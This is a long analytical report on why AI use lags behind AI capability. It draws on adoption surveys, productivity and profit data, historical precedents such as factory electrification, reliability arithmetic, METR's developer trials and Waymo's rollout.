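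Those answers imply that about 38 per cent of all workers used AI in a given week, but only about 13 per cent used it every day. A separate survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, put weekly use at 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so the weekly figure is probably about right.

### Firms that use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, payment data from the business spending platform Ramp, and the Census Bureau's business survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth estimate, from senior executives.

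| Source of the estimate | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey survey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90 per cent |
| Executive survey, published early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use by the firm | 69 per cent |
| Ramp payments, September 2026 | US businesses on Ramp's platform | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9 per cent |
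| Census Bureau survey, to 1 November 2026 | A representative sample of US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0 per cent |

Much of the range comes from firm size. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas the Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally. Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees in the Census data were using AI by early October, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share for last winter from 18 to 32 per cent.

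Ramp's figure misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). It can also count a firm that pays for a subscription nobody uses.

Even when weighted by employment, the Census figure is lower than what workers report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts AI use in late 2025 at about 18 per cent of firms and 41 per cent of workers. Weighting by employment closes more than half of that gap. Some of the rest probably arises because the person who fills in the survey for a firm doesn't know which colleagues use chatbots.

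The Census Bureau's survey gives a clearer picture of the trend in AI use than of its level. The Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and the results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show use rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Earlier figures are not directly comparable, because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the measured share jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent when the Bureau extended the question to any business function.

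The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference to the results, since the next two were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

AI adoption by firms has already seemed to stall once, only to rise later. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on the same survey, in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling. Willison updated the chart a year later, and it showed use by companies with 250 or more employees rising from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

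### The share of work

A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee or every employee uses it, so neither kind of headcount measures how much work involves AI. The Real-Time Population Survey also covers hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 per cent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 per cent in the second half of 2024. Those who used it in the week surveyed did so for 16 per cent of their hours, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

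Workers estimated that AI had saved them 2.2 per cent of all working hours. If so, in every 100 working hours, work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 without it, a saving of about a quarter.

The Census Bureau's survey of workers gives a similar result. Among those who had used AI in the past week, 25 per cent said it saved them less than an hour, 31 per cent one to two hours, 15 per cent three to four hours, and 15 per cent more than four. Another 10 per cent said it saved them nothing, and 3 per cent said they lost time. If those who saved more than four hours saved six on average, which is a guess, the mean saving is about two hours per user. Across all workers, that is roughly 2 per cent of working time. But both surveys rely on people guessing how long a job would have taken without AI, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

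Pedregal's 5 percent is close to the share of work hours in which people use AI. Not all of the other 94 percent of hours could use it, because a great deal of work consists of lifting, driving, cooking or caring for somebody.

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and their colleagues, the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, also studied individual tasks. They used a Labor Department database that lists about 2,000 work activities and rates how important each is to each occupation. They showed respondents the ten most important activities for their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which of those AI regularly helped them complete. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

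A column for the St. Louis Fed describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. The highest rates are 61.3 per cent for reading documents to gather technical information and 60.7 per cent for preparing research reports. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or present a menu to a customer.

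This is the best evidence that a capability overhang exists. For many desk tasks, a substantial minority of people find AI useful enough to use regularly, while most people doing the same task don't. Some of the others may have tried it and found it didn't suit their version of the task, so the difference may not all be wasted potential. The rates also count people rather than output, so someone who asks AI to tidy up an occasional report may count the same as someone who has it draft every one.

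By this measure, the overhang is smaller in software, the field where AI is strongest. About 80 per cent of computer programmers use AI at work, compared with 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks, so "very early" is a poor description of deployment in software. Figures for hours probably also understate programmers' use of AI, because an agent can work for hours while its user does something else. The engineer who supervised the rewrite of Bun worked for 11 days, but a survey of that engineer's hours would not measure how much work Claude did.

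Anthropic's Economic Index measures AI use by studying conversations instead of workers. Claude reads anonymised transcripts and answers set questions about each one, such as how complex the task was, how much Claude did on its own and whether it succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The March 2026 edition sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19 per cent of use on Claude's own site, down from 24 per cent, according to a summary of that *Anthropic Economic Index report*. People were apparently using Claude for more kinds of work, but programmers were also moving from the site to other ways of running Claude, which would change the mix of tasks by itself.

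The June edition of Anthropic's Index added the first results of a user survey and labels for what each conversation produced. The Index is good at showing what people do with Claude, but it can't show how early deployment is because it doesn't record the work people do without Claude.

### OpenAI's measure of the overhang

OpenAI tried to measure the overhang directly in its January report, which defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how a typical person uses them. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had defined it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Use and value are different, since a company could use every feature of ChatGPT and earn nothing from it, or earn a lot from one simple use.

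OpenAI measured use by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It called them "thinking capabilities". Among subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, the power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Each of the power user's messages used almost three times as many, and the rest of the gap comes from sending more messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

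OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that people in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens as people in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay for it there may be unusually keen users, which may partly explain the ranking.

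The sevenfold gap compares users with each other, not with what the model could do for them. Heavy users of spreadsheets or search engines presumably also do several times as much with them as typical users. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. The gap would disappear if every subscriber used as many tokens as the power user, whether or not anyone benefited.

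*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, from the German technology site heise, makes a similar objection. It argues that a count of reasoning tokens can't show that anyone became more productive, and that OpenAI can't see how much a country uses other companies' models. It also questions OpenAI's concern that 19 per cent of active users on its business plan had never used data analysis, since some may have no data to analyse. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in getting people to use its product more.

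The report offers some evidence of value from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use more features and save more time, so the features may not explain the time saved. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, went further than this evidence allows when he wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the same token count as seven times the "amount of intelligence", as Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*.

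OpenAI is probably right that typical users do far less with AI than they could. The task survey supports this better than the token count, because it covers every company's products and compares people who do the same work.

### Output and profit

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote in an October 2026 note that American productivity figures show no lift from AI so far. He used a measure of total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labour and capital in use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

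The surveys of hours suggest that any lift in productivity should be small. The share of working time that AI saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent in a little over a year and a half. Even if workers had used all the saved time to produce more, this would have added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which is smaller than ordinary swings in the economy. Slok's finding therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect, though it is evidence against a very large one. If AI alone had raised output per hour by 5 per cent over the year, economists would have seen it unless productivity had fallen sharply for other reasons.

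Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, with 37 per cent crediting AI with some improvement in operating profit, though that improvement could have been tiny. They answered later than the executives in the other survey and often worked for very large companies.

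Slok was more pessimistic about profits, writing in his note that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". As evidence, Lichtenberg reports that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the technology giants known as the Magnificent 7 and flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the seven giants' margins had risen from around 15 to 25 per cent in three years, while those of the other 493 companies had stayed near 10. But this doesn't compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, because several of the seven make money by selling AI, or the chips and computing power behind it, and the other 493 include many technology firms.

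One would also expect flat margins if AI saves only as much time as workers report. Suppose a company spends 30 per cent of its revenue on wages and has a margin of 10 per cent. If AI saves 2.2 per cent of its staff's hours and the company cuts its wage bill to match, the margin rises to about 10.7 per cent, before the company pays for the AI. If competitors make the same saving and lower their prices, the margin may not rise at all, and customers get the benefit. Other forces can easily hide a change this small. Slok (2026) pointed out in an August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, that margins in health care had halved since 2015.

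Slok's evidence shows that AI has not yet transformed profits across American business, but averages like these can't establish that the effect is "zero". He also says that mainstream companies are pulling back and have begun to treat AI as a cost. That is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in AI use in the Census survey, although a company could use AI more widely and still spend less as prices fall. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, expects the investment to pay off eventually.

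### Call centres

Averages for the whole economy can hide a large effect in one industry. Call centres are a good place to look for one, because the work consists of conversations and much of it is routine. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. All eight were in the past two years, and the latest fall was the steepest.

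Revelio found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to grow in step with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT launched, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the decline. A change specific to call centres other than AI still could, such as customers switching to self-service apps and websites.

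In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, contact-centre and business-process firms instead added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Slok has argued that AI is helping offshore call centres expand, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

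Both sets of figures can be right. Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries, and some of the lost work may have moved to Manila. The Philippine total also includes back-office work, and it runs only to the end of 2025, before the steepest fall in Revelio's data.

Neither total isolates the effect of AI. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, notes that Philippine firms might have hired even more people without automation. He cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour. At that rate, a call centre with 5.3 per cent fewer staff could handle about 9 per cent more issues than before. But if lower costs brought in 20 per cent more business, it would have to hire. Employment can fall or rise when AI is useful, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of its value to employers.

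In the Census Bureau's survey of last winter, 95.7 per cent of firms across all industries said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said it had increased it and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. More recently, Goldman Sachs found that US industries outside manufacturing that use more AI now tend to have slower employment growth. A Stanford study from August found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. Both findings are correlations, but they could be early signs of an effect that the Census question tends to miss, because a manager who decides not to replace a departing junior may not think of that as AI reducing employment.

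## Why use lags behind ability

Americans use generative AI in only about 6 per cent of their working hours, although it could apparently help with many more. One explanation is that the models are good enough but organisations are slow to adopt them. A company has to approve the purchase, connect the model to its data, train its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and reorganise the work. The rival explanation is that the models lack something the work needs, such as reliability or the capacity to learn on the job. On this view, the gap between ability and use is partly an illusion, because the tests that make AI look so able don't measure those things.

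The deployment claim depends on whether organisations or the models themselves are holding back use. If organisations are, today's models will yield far more once companies catch up. Otherwise, much of that value will arrive only with better models.

### How factories switched to electricity

The best-known precedent for a slow payoff is the electric motor. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, used it in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why companies had bought so many computers without becoming measurably more productive. According to History News Network's outline of his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors then supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American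 factories.

Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because their buildings had been designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine and arranged them to suit the shafts, not the order of the work. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the belts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

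The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), this cut the energy needed to run machinery but, more importantly, let manufacturers get more output from the same labour and capital. Electric motors accounted for about half of factory power around 1920, roughly 40 years after the first power stations. David linked them to about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity during the 1920s.

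Many owners had good reason to wait until their steam-powered factories wore out, since a building that still made money wasn't worth demolishing. A company that gives its staff a chatbot today but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the old belts.

Missing abilities were also part of the reason for the delay. Over those 40 years, motors improved and electricity became much cheaper, so a factory owner in 1920 was buying a better product than one in 1885. David returned to the comparison with computers in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, answering sceptics who thought the two cases had little in common. David also argued that the competing explanations for the missing productivity gains could all be true, since the shift to a new general-purpose technology would probably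 produce all of these effects at once.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned a similar idea into an economic model. New technology forces companies to invest in things that accountants barely record, such as new procedures, retrained staff and cleaned-up data. Companies pay for these investments immediately but benefit from them later.

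Suppose a company's 100 employees make goods worth $10 million a year. In its first year with AI, five of them rewrite procedures instead of making goods. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent, even though the five have produced something of lasting value. The next year all 100 make goods again, and the new procedures raise their output to $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by nearly 16 per cent, but the real improvement over the two years is 10 per cent. A chart of measured productivity is shaped like a J, because the line dips and then climbs above where it began.

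Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to American data on computer hardware and software. Once they counted the hidden investment, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

A J-curve could also explain why Torsten Slok found no effect of AI in the productivity statistics. If workers spend as many hours learning to use AI and changing how they work as it saves them, output won't rise yet. But a disappointing technology also takes time and money at first without producing gains, so an early dip doesn't show that a rise will follow. It would be better evidence if the companies that first invested in new procedures were now outperforming similar companies that didn't.

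### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a broader theory on such precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods, products and working habits develop at different speeds. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

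| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps | The last mile of development; ability without reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

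According to an account from the technology publisher O'Reilly, adaptation takes the longest of these stages because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study these limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing itself could be quicker, and don't treat the delay as a reason to dismiss AI.

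An earlier restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. If so, a better model won't remove them. The consultant Mark Neely makes the same point about ordinary companies in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), blaming approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks. He writes that some exist for good reasons and others are "simply habit wearing a compliance badge", but he offers no data on how many fall into each group.

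*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. It also disputes the evidence that AI adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. By the survey estimates in the previous section, that share has grown by about half in under two years, which is fast, though from a low base.

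The prediction that adoption will take decades also assumes that existing organisations will keep doing the work. A new company has no old procedures to change, much as a new factory in 1920 had no shafts to remove. If companies built around AI can undercut their older rivals, the economy could adapt as fast as customers switch.

### Whether users or products are at fault

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference in February 2026 that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already made similar arguments, which are convenient for companies that sell AI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*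 describes these arguments as the industry's new story about itself.

Chatterji is probably right about what workers do, but a short course on choosing the right size of task wouldn't fix the problem, because AI is so uneven that the right size is hard to judge. GPT-5 was dependable on some of METR's two-hour tasks and hopeless on others, so knowing how long a task takes wouldn't tell a worker whether to hand it over. Workers would need less skill to use a model that behaved more predictably.

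In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the independent technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" seems like a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that people don't yet want it enough to use it regularly. When he wrote, only 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and four in five had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. He argues that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

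Evans argues that use lags because someone still has to invent the right products, not because organisations are slow or models are weak. Use should jump when those products arrive, even if they run on old models. Coding agents fit this account, because an agent opens the files, runs the tests and proposes a change, so the programmer doesn't start from an empty text box. But the models inside those agents also improved, so we can't tell from the agents' success how much the product contributed. Evans's figures are weaker evidence about offices, because they cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who want a recipe twice a week.

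### Workers who never learn the job

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the models themselves lack something essential. They can't go on learning from experience after training, an ability called "continual learning", and he considers this a huge bottleneck. He had tried using models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips from his interviews and help write essays. Although these short language tasks ought to suit a language model, he rated the results five out of ten. He was most bothered that the model didn't improve with practice. He could rewrite its instructions, but he couldn't coach it as he would a new assistant.

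A model can start out better than a new bookkeeper and still be less useful six months later, because it doesn't learn on the job as she does. In her first month she is slow and asks a lot of questions. By her sixth she knows that one supplier always invoices twice and that the sales director's receipts arrive late, though nobody has written this down. The model's user can keep a file of notes for it, but somebody first has to notice what belongs in the file.

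Patel (2025) took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel doubted that this spending made sense if models would soon learn as people do, since they could then pick up such skills at work. He expected companies to announce partial solutions during 2026 and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Recent models have improved at an unfamiliar board game, which looks like the partial progress he predicted, and he has since brought his forecasts forward.

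Ordinary hiring gives him a good argument. Companies take on strangers all the time, and each one needs training, access to data and somebody to answer for their mistakes. If a model could do the whole job, the same companies should be able to take it on too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because employers can use references and long experience to judge what a new accountant will be like, and an agent that can read every file is an unfamiliar security risk. But these seem more like reasons for a delay of a year or two than of decades.

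But AI's lack of learning can't explain why some workers use AI regularly and others in the same occupation don't. Both groups can buy the same models, with the same poor memory. The difference must come from habit, permission and training, or from the details of their work.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Reliability is another ability that models may lack. Suppose a job has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the job is:

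P = pⁿ

If a job takes 20 steps and a model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A model that looks excellent on single steps would therefore fail at nearly two-thirds of such jobs.

| Success at each step | Success at a 20-step job |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 90 per cent |
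| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent |

Now suppose the job takes a person an hour, and checking the model's version takes 20 minutes. If the check finds a mistake, the person does the job from scratch. If the model is right 36 per cent of the time, the average is 20 minutes plus 64 per cent of an hour, or about 58 minutes, so the model saves almost no time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the average is 26 minutes. Use could therefore stay low while models improve a great deal, then rise quickly once they save enough time to be worth checking.

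An automatic check can improve reliability as much as a better model can. If a test catches nine out of ten bad steps and the model gets a second try at each, the success rate per step rises from 95 per cent to about 99.3 per cent, and the 20-step job succeeds 86 per cent of the time. Programmers already have such tests, which may explain why agents spread first in programming.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent may notice an early mistake and repair it, and a model's mistakes may cluster in a few difficult jobs, leaving the others without errors. Either would raise the figure above 36 per cent. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan are among the researchers who propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. They are the best-known supporters of the slow-organisations explanation, so on this point they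 partly agree with its critics.

Reliability also depends on whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model can't answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent means about 24 wrong answers, and 4 per cent means one or two.

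It is sensible to require a person to approve every letter AI writes if the model guesses about half the time when it lacks the answer. So some of the caution that people blame on organisations is a response to the models' guessing. The low rates for Gemini show that developers can reduce guessing a great deal with current methods. These figures probably overstate the problem for tasks where an agent has the right documents, because it can often look facts up.

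### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 that removed most organisational obstacles. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they already meant to do, most taking an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), according to METR's report on the follow-up trial (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

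These developers didn't need approval from a purchasing department or compliance officer to use the tools. They were working on code they knew very well, so the AI had less information about each project than they did. This is strong evidence that early-2025 AI lacked something their work required. But inexperience with the tools may have contributed to the result, and the study included only 16 developers.

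The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed it.

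METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, got a 20 per cent speed-up by choosing assumptions that favour AI. It presents that figure as a test of the selection problem, not as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up.

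The change between the trials fits the missing-abilities explanation, because the models had improved and the developers' projects had no new management. But the original developers had also gained more practice with AI by then, and the data can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The better model helped immediately, without any change in anybody's organisation. But this was a small pilot on an easily checked task, so the same might not hold for writing a strategy.

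Doing one task faster also doesn't necessarily make a team deliver faster. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post, argues that agreeing on requirements, reviewing code and testing it still slow teams down. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time from idea to release, an AI that writes it five times as fast shortens the whole process by only 24 per cent. To save much more time, the team has to shorten the other 70 per cent. The economist Daron Acemoglu writes in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require organisational adjustment, complementary investments and better skills.

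People may also spend the time they save on less valuable work. For instance, someone might use AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken days but that the project hardly needs. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce at most twice as much value. Even the claimed gains in value may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

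### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo shows how slowly a capable system can spread. Google began the project in 2009. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles.

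Much of the delay has causes other than the cars' driving ability. Waymo needs vehicles, depots and permission in each place it operates. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people protecting the status quo even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

But on 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways, after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Nobody crashed, but nearly any human driver would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix. Regulators have to consider a system's worst possible behavior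 as well as its average, so a car can be much safer than people overall and still lack an ability it needs for wider use.

Most office AI should spread faster than Waymo's cars, because a developer can send a new model to every customer on the same day and writing errors seldom injure anyone. Waymo's rollout is a better guide for work where a single rare mistake can do serious harm, such as prescribing drugs or moving large sums of money.

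### What would tell the explanations apart

Low use by itself fits both explanations, but they make different predictions about what should happen next:

| Situation | If organisations are slow | If models lack abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar companies use the same model | The one that reorganises its work gains far more | Both run into the same failures |
| A company gets a better model and changes nothing else | Little happens | Use and savings rise within months |
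| New companies build themselves around AI | They soon undercut older rivals | They need nearly as many staff as their rivals |
| AI spreads slowly in some fields | Those with strict rules and many approvals | Those with long projects and results that are hard to check |

AI companies are a useful test because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. METR, which concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes. Other companies might therefore gain a lot by organising themselves in the same way, at least for work with clear answers. But OpenAI's agents still often fail at its own researchers' tasks, and reluctance to adopt AI doesn't explain those failures.

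Both explanations predict fast adoption in programming, because programmers can test a tool's output and can often install the tool themselves, so adoption there can't settle the question. Fields where the predictions differ would be more informative. Diagnosis from medical records is easy to check against known cases but subject to strict rules, whereas marketing strategy is hard to check but has few rules. If AI takes over more of the work in marketing strategy than in diagnosis, that would point to slow organisations, while the opposite result would point to missing abilities.

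A trial could measure both causes at once by randomly dividing similar companies into four groups. One group would get a better model, one paid help with reorganising its work, one both, and one neither. The group given both might gain much more than the combined gains of the groups given only one. Similarly, factory owners got the full benefit of cheap electricity and better motors only in buildings designed for them.

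## What existing models could still yield if progress stopped

Suppose no AI model ever became more capable than the best ones available in December 2026. Companies could still cut prices, build better software around the models and use them for more of their work. According to the deployment claim, these changes alone would yield large returns. Whether they would depends on what exactly has stopped:

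- Frozen files: developers release no new models, so everyone keeps using the ones that exist today.
- Frozen frontier: developers release new models, including smaller and cheaper ones, but none is better than today's best.
- Frozen methods: developers find no better ways to train models, but keep applying the old ways to new data.

The thought experiment requires that either the model files or the frontier be frozen. If only methods were frozen, models would still get better at whatever work companies had collected data on, and Masad's plan to automate one sector after another could go ahead.

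Better software around a model can greatly improve its results without changing the model, as Astra's adapted harness on ARC-AGI-3 and Microsoft's MAI-DxO showed. Such software probably helps less with the kind of judgement that leading models lacked when Epoch AI tested them on its staff's own work.

Chips would limit the use of existing models less than one might expect. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

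### How much of the price fall would continue

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

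Luna is a different model from o3, and nobody made o3 itself 725 times cheaper. If OpenAI had stopped training models in January 2025, customers would still be using o3, and its price would have fallen only as far as cheaper chips, more efficient software and lower profit margins allowed.

Cheaper chips alone explain little of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power. AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, so computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper (the sixth root of 13).

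*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly overall, by five- to tenfold a year, and attributed the fall to competition, hardware and better algorithms. It estimated that algorithms contributed about threefold. Multiplying that by 1.5 for chips gives roughly 4.6-fold, and competition would explain the rest. Most algorithmic gains reach customers as new models, but some, such as storing a model's weights less precisely or answering many requests in one batch, also work on existing models. If model weights were frozen, prices would probably fall somewhere between 1.5- and 4.6-fold a year.

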